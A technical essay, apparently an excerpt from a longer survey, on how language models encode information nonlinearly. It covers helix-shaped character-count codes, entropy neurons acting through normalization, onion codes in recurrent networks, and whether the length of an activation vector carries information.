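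The resolution argument also explains why the codes are straighter near the output. The count of remaining characters has to be precise only when few are left, so the model has fewer values to separate.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran an experiment that bears on this question, though it doesn't settle it. They trained a small addition to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B so that its layer 5 activations came closer to an ideal shape for the character count. The training never used the model's predictions. They then measured how many characters too early the model broke lines:

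| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle only | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| Correct line breaks (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

A straight target was almost as good as the helix, but training toward a line controls only one coordinate of the activation, and the others can improve too. When Todd and colleagues copied just the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement came from other changes, so we can't tell from the table which shape the later layers read, or whether the curvature matters less than Gurnee and colleagues suggest.

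The shape mattered more for questions about months. Todd and colleagues trained the model's codes for the starting month and the number of months to add, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3% when the targets were circles but only to 60.5% when they were straight lines.

### Discrete features or a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional linear probes and interventions, which worked poorly, partly because the researchers were looking for the wrong quantities. They made progress with a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

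Ten of these features respond to the character count. Each is active over a limited range, for example from 35 to 55 characters or from 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. At most counts, two features are active. As the count rises, one fades out while the next fades in, and the weighted sum of their vectors moves along the curve. Together, the ten features closely reproduce the 150 average activations, with slight kinks near each feature's vector.

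Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose the count features have the strengths f₁(i), f₂(i), … and the vectors d₁, d₂, …, and the width features have the strengths g₁(k), g₂(k), … and the vectors e₁, e₂, …. The head's score is then

the sum over all pairs m, n of fₘ(i) × gₙ(k) × (Qdₘ) · (Keₙ)

The last factor is a fixed number for each pair. It is large for pairs such as "the current line has 35 to 50 characters" and "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters". Ten features on each side would require 100 such numbers. The geometric description replaces them all with one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort required by the feature description a "complexity tax".

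The feature description is easier to obtain because researchers don't need to know in advance which variable to look for. Fitting a curve requires labels for the variable and is difficult for concepts without a natural scale.

This duality only partly supports the strong linear representation hypothesis. The activation is a sum of ten fixed vectors scaled by feature strengths. This is a better defense of the hypothesis than defining one feature for every value, because the crosscoder found the features without labels, and dictionaries of different sizes found very similar ranges. But each strength rises and then falls as the count increases, and the crosscoder has to apply a threshold to a dot product to compute it. Describing the activation as a sum of features also leaves out their order and the fact that a single rotation explains all their interactions.

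Other dictionaries split curves less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined how they represented variables such as temperature, colour and the year. The autoencoders covered each curve with many local features, some of which overlapped. For the year, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade. Ideally, a few features would span the subspace that contains a curve and be active together for all its values.

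That makes it hard to recover a curve from its features. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three variables and tested which measures would group them correctly. Cosine similarity between the features' vectors failed, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekday and month circles. Measures based on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked much better. A search using one of these measures also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

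### The same code in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the character curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and examined seven models in detail. The best linear probes reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The probes worked best between layers 3 and 18, later than in Haiku.

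In the stronger models, the average activations formed an ordered curve that was simpler than Haiku's. Three dimensions contained at least 94% of the variance in every model except GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve turned by about 1.9° per character, or roughly one full turn over the whole line. Todd and colleagues later extended the range to 300 characters and found no second turn in those three dimensions, so "helix" describes the curve only over the shorter range.

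GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more, since some datasets contain far more text with fixed line widths.

T-Tech did not intervene on the models or examine their attention heads. Todd and colleagues intervened on Llama-3.1-8B by removing the three main dimensions of the count at layer 5. The average error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. This shows that an open model uses the subspace, but not that its heads twist one curve onto another.

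The closest match to Haiku's heads is in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), two of whom had worked on the Haiku study. The team gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" and found three attention heads in layer 18 that read the target length. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end.

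The same heads work when the text only implies a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length followed by the start of a third. The model stores the length at the token that closes each string. When they replaced the activations at those tokens with activations from a prompt whose strings were shorter, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

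They then compared the heads' keys for different target lengths with their queries for different positions in the string. Both lie on curves. In two heads, a query matched a key best when the position was about equal to the target length. In the third, the best match was shifted toward longer targets. The similarities also show ringing. This is the same arrangement as in Haiku, but in a different model and on a different task. However, only similarities and plots support the shape, because the interventions tested only where the model stores the length.

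Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where these heads were active and found the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables, so the comparison is not limited to line breaks.

Results for other ordered variables are more mixed. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They counted how many dimensions contained 90% of the variance between the average activations. They also gave each attention head a "twist score", which is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among these averages before and after the head's query map is applied.

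| Variable | Dimensions for 90% of variance | Highest twist score, Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Highest twist score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 2 to 3 | 0.21, 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 1 to 4 | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Size of a number | 4 to 5 | 0.21, 0.29 | 0.72 |

Bassi and Tomar say the results for bracket depth and table columns replicate Haiku's curve. But a code with more than 90% of its variance in one dimension is nearly straight, whereas Haiku's needed six dimensions for 95%. Bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B hardly forms a scale, because the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction and only depth 0 is clearly different.

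Codes may be simpler when a token itself reveals the value, and more complex when the model has to combine information from many positions, as it does for indentation. The character count, which depends on every token since the last newline, would fit this pattern. The pattern is tentative because it rests on so few variables.

In Qwen3-4B, the heads with the highest twist scores for indentation kept the levels in order, while those for the size of numbers scrambled theirs. Bassi and Tomar see the indentation heads as doing what Haiku's heads do, but the twist score can't establish this. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so a head that only rotated a circle would get a score of zero. The score also covers only the queries, whereas Haiku's mechanism depends on how queries line up with keys. Bassi and Tomar's interventions showed that a few dimensions contain most of the information that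 probes use, but did not test whether the models' predictions depend on that information.

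## Codes that use a vector's length

The weekday, number and character-count codes place each value at a different point on a curve. A network can also encode information in a vector's length. In a transformer, length matters mainly because normalization divides by it. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that store several tokens along the same directions at different scales.

### What normalization hides

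Normalization divides the activation x by r(x), so doubling x leaves the next block's input unchanged. A code that used only the activation's overall length would therefore have no effect on that block.

The change in length can still matter later, because the block adds its update to the unnormalized activation. The longer the activation is, the less a given update can turn it. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the block writes (0, 1). The sum is (1, 1), at 45° to the first axis. If the activation had been (2, 0), the block would have written the same update, and the sum would be (2, 1), at 27°. The next normalization removes the difference in length but not the difference in angle.

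A vector added off to one side has a more immediate effect. Let the activation be p + q, where q is perpendicular to p, and suppose that the next matrix W ignores q completely, so Wq = 0. After RMSNorm, with its scale factors γ merged into W, the reader gets

W(p + q) / r(p + q) = Wp / r(p + q), with r(p + q) = √((|p|² + |q|²) / d)

Only the denominator depends on q, so adding q shrinks everything that W reads by the factor |p| / √(|p|² + |q|²).

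Here q changes the result even though the matrix discards it. This is an exception to step 2 of the argument from linear maps, the claim that information the map discards cannot affect what the reader does.

At the output layer, the shrinking changes the model's confidence. Suppose three tokens have the logits 4, 2 and 0 when q is zero:

| Length of q relative to p | Logits | Probability of the top token |
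|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.77 |
| 1.73 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.26, 0.63, 0 | 0.55 |

The order of the tokens never changes, but their probabilities move closer together. The logits halve when q is 1.73 times as long as p, the rest of the activation, but they shrink by only 0.5% when q is a tenth as long as p.

### Entropy neurons

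Some neurons in language models work this way. Earlier work on GPT-2 found neurons in the last MLP that had unusually large output weights but seemed to have almost no effect on the logits. They became known as entropy neurons because changing their activity changed the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. Weight decay would probably have shrunk such large weights during training if they did nothing useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out what the neurons do.

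The output matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. If the 768-dimensional space is split into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to each, the response falls to nearly zero around the 755th. The matrix therefore barely responds to the last dozen or so directions, and the six entropy neurons studied write almost entirely into them.

To test whether entropy neurons act through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the entropy neurons' effect on the loss much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it.

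Similar neurons appeared in seven models from five families. The largest was LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. In general, the more of a neuron's output lay in directions that the output matrix maps to roughly zero, the more of its effect came through normalization.

These neurons can limit the loss from confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. The model becomes very confident during a repeat because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When the researchers capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Disabling the main induction head made the neuron much less active, so the neuron responds, at least indirectly, to the repetition. On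 ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented much larger losses on confident wrong ones.

Because of this link to repetition, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigated whether entropy neurons also regulate how much a model copies from its context. Entropy neurons probably don't account for every difference in confidence. Training a model to follow instructions changes how confident it is, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after such training, with very similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain the change. Since that comparison covers the neurons' weights, it doesn't show whether the same neurons are more or less active after training.

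An entropy neuron stores its signal linearly. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, where a linear probe could look for that vector as it would for any other. Only the neuron's effect on the output is nonlinear. The log-odds between tokens are linear in the normalized residual stream, as the strict case of the output layer requires, but not in the residual stream before normalization.

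Entropy neurons are therefore more of a problem for a common shortcut than for the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers often estimate a component's contribution to the prediction by multiplying its output by the output matrix and treating the normalization divisor as a constant. This estimate is close to zero for an entropy neuron.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on the divisor, they should stop working when it is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor with its average over many tokens, a fixed number, which makes the step linear. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement.

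The final models were almost as good as the originals. On a filtered collection of text, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling." But they think LayerNorm does provide a small, lasting benefit, because longer training didn't close the gap.

The same three entropy neurons appear in three versions of GPT-2 Medium: the original, one without LayerNorm, and a control that had the extra training but kept LayerNorm. Fixing these neurons at their average activations increased the loss in the original and had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The increase was smaller in the control than in the original, so the extra training accounts for part of the decline. But the formula predicts that the effect will disappear completely without LayerNorm, because a vector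 that the output matrix maps to zero cannot affect the logits when the divisor is constant.

The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large to be caused only by the loss of the entropy neurons, since attention layers and MLPs also receive more variable inputs.

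Normalization also puts a ceiling on every logit, because it gives the last activation a roughly fixed length. Without it, an unusual input can produce a very long activation and arbitrarily large logits. On three of 10,000 unfiltered texts, the version of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, without LayerNorm made wrong predictions with such high confidence that its loss reached 5 million on some tokens. Those texts contained characters or character combinations missing from the data used for the extra training.

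Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from the constant-divisor shortcut. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the estimated effect on the correct token's logit differed from the true direct effect by 49% of its average size. Without LayerNorm, the error was exactly zero.

Other models use the same divisor in earlier layers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes "residual sinks," a few coordinates of the residual stream that take extremely large values. These coordinates increase the RMSNorm divisor, which shrinks all the others. The learned scale factors γ for the large coordinates are small, so the next matrix receives little of them directly. Entropy neurons also shrink the rest of the residual stream by increasing the divisor, but their direct effect is small because they write in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero.

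In those experiments, architectures without normalization had no such outliers but performed worse or were less stable. Adding a gate that gave the model another way to rescale its activations reduced the outliers without hurting performance. This is consistent with the GPT-2 result, because Baroni and colleagues started from models already trained with LayerNorm, and a trained network may be able to do without a component that it needed during training.

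### A recurrent network that stores tokens at different scales

Entropy neurons use a vector's length to adjust a prediction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that use length to store content.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector h, its state, which it updates after each token. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design, partly because newer state-space models such as Mamba also carry a state from token to token. For an input vector x, a GRU computes

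z = σ(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)

m = σ(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)

c = tanh(W₃x + U₃(m ⊙ h) + b₃)

new h = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ c

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1 and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The vector c is the proposed new content, and m determines how much of the old state goes into that proposal. The gate z sets the mixture. Where an entry of z is 0, the state keeps its old value, and where it is 1, the new content replaces it.

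Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions to repeat a sequence. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and had to output the same tokens in order. At each output step, it received its own previous output as input. The smallest network repeated 95% of new sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more dimensions repeated 100%, after rounding.

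The smallest networks used the same 30 token directions for all 9 positions and recorded the position by scale. The first token had the largest scale, the second a smaller one, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer to get at the next. A separate direction for every token at every position would have taken 9 × 30 = 270 directions, far more than these networks have dimensions.

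The scales arise from the gates. In the network with 64 dimensions, all entries of the gate z decline gradually and together over the sequence, so each new token enters the state more weakly than the last. In the network with 1,024 dimensions, each entry closes sharply at its own time, so different entries preserve different positions and each position gets its own subspace.

### How the network peels the layers

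Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified version in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous one. Suppose there are three tokens, A, B and C, with perpendicular vectors of length one, and the sequence is B, A, B. The state is then

h = 1 × B + 0.4 × A + 0.16 × B = 0.4 A + 1.16 B

To decode it, the network outputs the token with the largest coefficient, subtracts that token at the current scale, and repeats:

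| Step | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.16 | B | 1 × B |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | A | 0.4 × A |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | B | 0.16 × B |

The scales have to shrink quickly enough that the earliest remaining token always has the largest coefficient. Any factor below one half is small enough. With a factor of 0.4, the coefficients of all later tokens add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67, which is less than the earliest token's coefficient of 1. With a factor of 0.6, the sequence B, A, A, A would give A a coefficient of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.18, and the network would wrongly output A first.

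Each output step uses a purely linear reading. The network takes one dot product per token and picks the highest. But the code as a whole is not linearly accessible, as the four possible sequences of two tokens from A and B show:

| Sequence | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.4 | 0 | A |
| A, B | 1 | 0.4 | B |
| B, A | 0.4 | 1 | A |
| B, B | 0 | 1.4 | B |

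All four states lie on a straight line, in the order shown. The first token changes once along this line, from A to B, so a threshold on one dot product can identify it. The second token alternates, so any such threshold gets at least one of the four sequences wrong. After the network subtracts the first token's contribution, a single threshold can identify the second token too.

Later tokens are much harder to read without peeling. The third token alternates across eight states along the line and the ninth across 512, just as the last digit of a binary number changes with every step. ReLU neurons could decode the ninth token, as two neurons decoded the animal code, but this would take roughly one neuron for each of the 511 changes. Peeling uses the same small reader nine times.

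### Edits and probes on the onion code

Before they found this code, Csordás and colleagues expected each position to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they used a version of distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues later applied to calendar questions, and copied the subspaces for chosen positions from one sequence to another.

When this failed in smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens. Pairs are useful because the network receives its last output token as input, so it can look up the pair that starts with that token and output the second token.

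The third kind of edit followed from the gradual closing of the gates. To replace the token at position j, they added

s(j) ⊙ (vector for the new token − vector for the old token)

with s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b, where γʲ is the j-th power of γ. They learned the token vectors and the parameters g, γ, β and b, with separate parameters for each dimension of the state, but the same token vectors served all positions. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence, averaged over five trained networks of each size:

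| Dimensions of the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At 64 dimensions, onion edits worked 87% of the time and linear edits almost never worked. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that the onion edit could not learn how scale depends on position, its success rate fell to 21%.

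The bottom rows show that a successful onion edit doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The largest networks have a clean linear subspace for each position, and the onion edit works on them too. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gates close in order in all the networks. An edit that scales each dimension separately can also approximate sharp closing. The evidence that the small networks use an onion code is therefore that onion edits work on them while linear edits fail.

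To test whether the linear edits failed because the method can't find subspaces in such a small state, the researchers trained networks that received no feedback while producing their output, and so couldn't remove each token after producing it. At 64 dimensions, these networks solved the task with a linear code, and pair edits worked 95% of the time, so the method can find subspaces in a state of this size.

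They also trained probes to recover the sequence from the final state of both kinds of network with 64 dimensions:

| Probe | Trained with feedback | Trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU, no feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU, with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

The onion probe predicts the first token with a small MLP, subtracts that token's vector at the appropriate scale, and continues with the next. It succeeds on both kinds of network, so its success doesn't show which code a network uses. In the networks trained with feedback, a linear probe and an ordinary MLP probe both fail almost completely, although the network itself can recover the whole sequence. Nonlinear probes are a common safeguard against missing a nonlinear code, but the MLP probe misses this one because it has to decode in one pass what the network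 decodes in up to nine.

The onion code therefore contradicts the strong LRH and the claim that any information a model uses must be linearly accessible, but not the narrower idea that each step reads with dot products.

How much the onion code matters for language models is uncertain. It suits tasks that use tokens in a fixed order, because the network can't read the fifth token until it has removed the first four. Numerical precision also limits how many layers the code can have, although it worked with 16-bit numbers. It was the only solution Csordás and colleagues found in the smallest networks, whereas larger ones had linear subspaces. They suspect that similar codes could appear in transformers, which also need to store a lot in limited dimensions, but they did not test this.

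### Overall length in language models

Normalization would not erase an onion code, because the code depends on the relative lengths of the parts that add up to the state. Rescaling the state leaves those proportions unchanged, and they affect the state's direction. In the two-token example, dividing each state by its length would keep all four sequences distinct. An entropy neuron also changes the direction of the activation. Experiments that separate an activation's direction from its overall length therefore test a different possibility, that the overall length carries information of its own.

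For several common concepts, it carries very little. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and, on two datasets, sentiment. One probe received the ordinary activation, a second received the activation rescaled to length one, and a third received only the length. These are the accuracies for the sentiment of sentences from film reviews:

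| Model | Ordinary activation | Length one | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |

Rescaling changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The length-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

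The length-only probe did no better in Gemma, where length varied widely, than in the Llama and Qwen models, where length may have varied too little to carry information. Three quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of the length at the last token of a prompt was 53% of its mean in Gemma, but only 6 to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models.

Length did matter when Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models. They rotated activations toward a concept's direction until the cosine similarity reached 0.7, which is a very strong edit. Perplexity on unrelated text rose to 152 times its normal value when they preserved the original length, and to 84 times when they also made the activations 20% longer. The models were badly damaged in both cases, but the difference is large, and the extra length had little effect on how well the steering worked. With a milder rotation, to a similarity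 of 0.3, the extra length made almost no difference to perplexity (1.71 against 1.69).

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept. This is hard to accept for the next block, because normalization gives it the same input whatever the activation's length. Length more likely matters through later updates, as in the example with (1, 0) and (2, 0). The same update turns a longer activation less, which shifts the balance toward what the stream already contains and away from what later layers add.

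The same effect helps interpret experiments that damage direction and length separately. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) edited the activations of Pythia-410M at eight middle layers. They either rotated each activation in a random direction or changed its length, by amounts chosen so that both edits moved it the same distance. Activations typically had lengths of 15 to 25.

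For a small edit (a distance of 1), rotation increased the loss by 0.368 and rescaling by 0.009, a ratio of about 43 when calculated from the unrounded values. Larger edits were also tested by measuring how often the model gave the higher probability to the correct verb form in pairs such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs". Without edits, it did so 89.5% of the time.

| Distance | Loss increase, rotation | Loss increase, rescaling | Verb accuracy, rotation | Verb accuracy, rescaling |
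|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.76 | 0.70 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 7.06 | 3.26 | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 7.72 | 4.60 | 67.4% | 53.5% |

Rotation damaged general prediction more than rescaling did, but rescaling did more damage to verb agreement. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles. To support this, they restored the original LayerNorm outputs at the edited layers, which undid 30% of the loss increase from rescaling but only 14% of the increase from rotation. Restoring the attention outputs undid 15% of the increase from rescaling and 28% of the increase from rotation.

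The result for verbs is harder to explain. A rotation of size 5 multiplies the model's perplexity by about 43 but leaves agreement almost intact. Vardhan and Teja propose that length encodes how deep a word sits in the grammatical structure of its sentence. But the correlation between length and depth was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.04, as expected from an edit that changes lengths at random. Their test also covers only one grammatical rule, with 200 pairs of sentences.

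They did find a little information in the length itself. A probe for a word's part of speech reached 82.3% accuracy with the full activation, 81.6% with the direction alone and 29.7% with the length alone; chance was 16.7%. So length can carry a little information about some properties, even though it carried almost none about the concepts that Aparin and Gaintseva tested.

Models differ in whether rotating a vector or changing its length does more damage. OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm like Pythia, was also much more sensitive to rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as rotations of equal size. Most recent language models use RMSNorm, so the Pythia result may not apply to them, but one small model is weak evidence of a general difference between the two kinds of normalization.

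*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that direction matters much more than length in ten more recent models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda edited the residual stream at an early layer, excluding the direction of the predicted token and the few directions along which prompts differ most. Scrambling the direction of the remainder while keeping its length changed the next-token probabilities by 2.85 nats on average, compared with 0.05 for halving its length. On a varied set of 84 prompts, the models produced exactly the same text as without the edit in 6% of cases after scrambling and in 39% after halving.

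These two edits differ in size, so comparing them doesn't show whether direction matters more for a given amount of change. Halving a vector moves it by half its length. Scrambling it typically makes it almost perpendicular to the original, which moves it by about 1.4 times its length, nearly three times as far. If the remainder also makes up most of the activation's length as well as most of its dimensions, halving it is close to a uniform rescaling, which normalization removes from the next block's input.

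## Codes that must be unpacked before use

Someone could accept that all the codes described so far exist and still doubt that they matter, on the grounds that a network has to convert information into linear form before using it. If so, an interpretability researcher could ignore the nonlinear version and study the layer where the linear version appears.

The Alignment Forum post *some costs of superposition* estimates how many features a network can store along nearly orthogonal directions. One commenter pointed out that a network could also store a feature in a form that takes several layers to decode, or not store it at all. The reply was that the network would then "need to unpack it before using it" and represent it as a linearly readable feature later.

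Elhage and colleagues had made a similar point in an appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*. They expected nonlinear compression to be worthwhile mainly for saving space in the residual stream over many layers, and they thought researchers could reverse-engineer it like any other circuit. Elhage and colleagues saw a fundamental problem only if a network did complex computation on information while it was still in a complicated nonlinear form, which they suspected was unlikely.

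The reply combines two claims: that a network must unpack information before using it, and that the unpacked version will appear somewhere a researcher can find it.

### Two numbers in one dimension

The appendix gives an example of nonlinear compression. Let x and y be numbers from 0 up to 1, and let Z be a whole number. The code stores both in a single number

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2. Then 3x = 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so t = 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. To decode t, multiply it by 3 to get 1.2 again. The whole part, 1, shows that x is between 1/3 and 2/3, so the best guess is 0.5. The remainder, 0.2, is y.

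If x and y are independent and uniformly distributed, the mean squared errors for the two numbers add up to 0.009. A one-dimensional linear code could store one number and leave the other to be guessed, or store their average. Either way, the total error is 0.083, about nine times as large.

Rounding makes the code jump. ReLU neurons can't reproduce jumps exactly, so a network would have to replace each one with a steep slope. Elhage and colleagues found that the code still beats linear compression when Z = 3 and these slopes are 0.1 wide.

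Decoding takes one MLP block. If we ignore normalization and make each slope in the decoder 0.01 wide, five neurons are enough to recover both numbers:

| Neuron | Output weight for y | Output weight for x |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(t − 0.3233) | −100 | 33.3 |
| ReLU(t − 0.3333) | 100 | −33.3 |
| ReLU(t − 0.6567) | −100 | 33.3 |
| ReLU(t − 0.6667) | 100 | −33.3 |

The estimate of x also needs a constant of 1/6. For t = 0.4, the first three neurons output 0.4, 0.0767 and 0.0667, and the others output 0. The weighted sums are 0.2 for y and 0.5 for x, which are the correct values. The decoder makes large errors only when t falls on one of the two steep slopes, which together cover 2% of t's range.

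Compression takes another block. Four neurons can produce the two steps in x, and two more can copy y into the code and erase the original numbers from the residual stream. Compressing and unpacking together then take 11 neurons in two blocks to save one dimension. Elhage and colleagues estimated 36 because they allowed two neurons for every line segment. The code is more worthwhile when more layers separate the two blocks, since the dimension is free for other uses in those layers.

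A linear probe would give very different results at different points. With exact jumps, these are the shares of variance it could explain:

| Position of the probe | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 100% | 100% |
| Between the two blocks | 79% | 11% |
| After decompression | 89% | 100% |

This is the situation the reply describes. A researcher who probes only between the blocks might conclude that the network has lost y, even though a probe after decompression finds it easily.

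Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against that conclusion in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, using an even simpler code. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension, and the activation is the first minus the second. A ReLU neuron recovers the first feature except when both are present. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, the neuron's R² is 0.99. The best linear probe has an R² of only 0.5, however rare the features are.

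### Using a code without writing it out

However, the block may use both unpacked numbers without writing either to the residual stream. Suppose the network needs only the product of y and the estimate of x. Within each third of the range of t, the estimate of x is constant and y rises linearly, so the product does too. The same five neurons can compute it with output weights 0.5, −16.67, 17.67, −50 and 51. For t = 0.4 they give 0.1, which is 0.5 × 0.2.

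A linear map from the five neurons can recover both numbers, so one could say that the unpacking took place inside the block. But whatever an MLP writes is a linear function of its neurons' outputs. If those neurons count as the place where information becomes linear, the claim that information is unpacked before use is true of every MLP and doesn't help explain how the network stores information between blocks. Shi and colleagues also point out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value.

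Even when a network represents a variable linearly, a researcher may overlook it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs in two ways, one based on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. It did both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer read both answers linearly. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. Methods that look for the directions with the most variance would mostly find the easy feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, which suggests that the gap arose partly because the network had learned the easy feature first.

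### How many dimensions nonlinear decoding saves

Packing two numbers into one dimension is atypical. Elhage and colleagues noted that both numbers in their example always matter, whereas most features of language are absent from most texts, and superposition already stores such features compactly. The usefulness of a more complicated decoder depends on how many dimensions it could save beyond those superposition already saves.

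The bounds by Garg and colleagues answer this for networks that store features linearly. With at most k of m features active in any one text, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for nonlinear decoding. A decoder that achieves this considers every set of feature values that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. For linear decoding, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k² / log k) log(m/k) are necessary. These are the figures for a million features, ignoring constant factors:

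| Active features (k) | Enough for nonlinear decoding | Necessary for linear decoding | Enough for linear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 30 | 310 | 2,800 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 | 138,000 |

With 100 active features, Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions would be enough for nonlinear decoding but far too few for linear decoding. The constants could change these figures a lot, but not how they grow with the number of active features.

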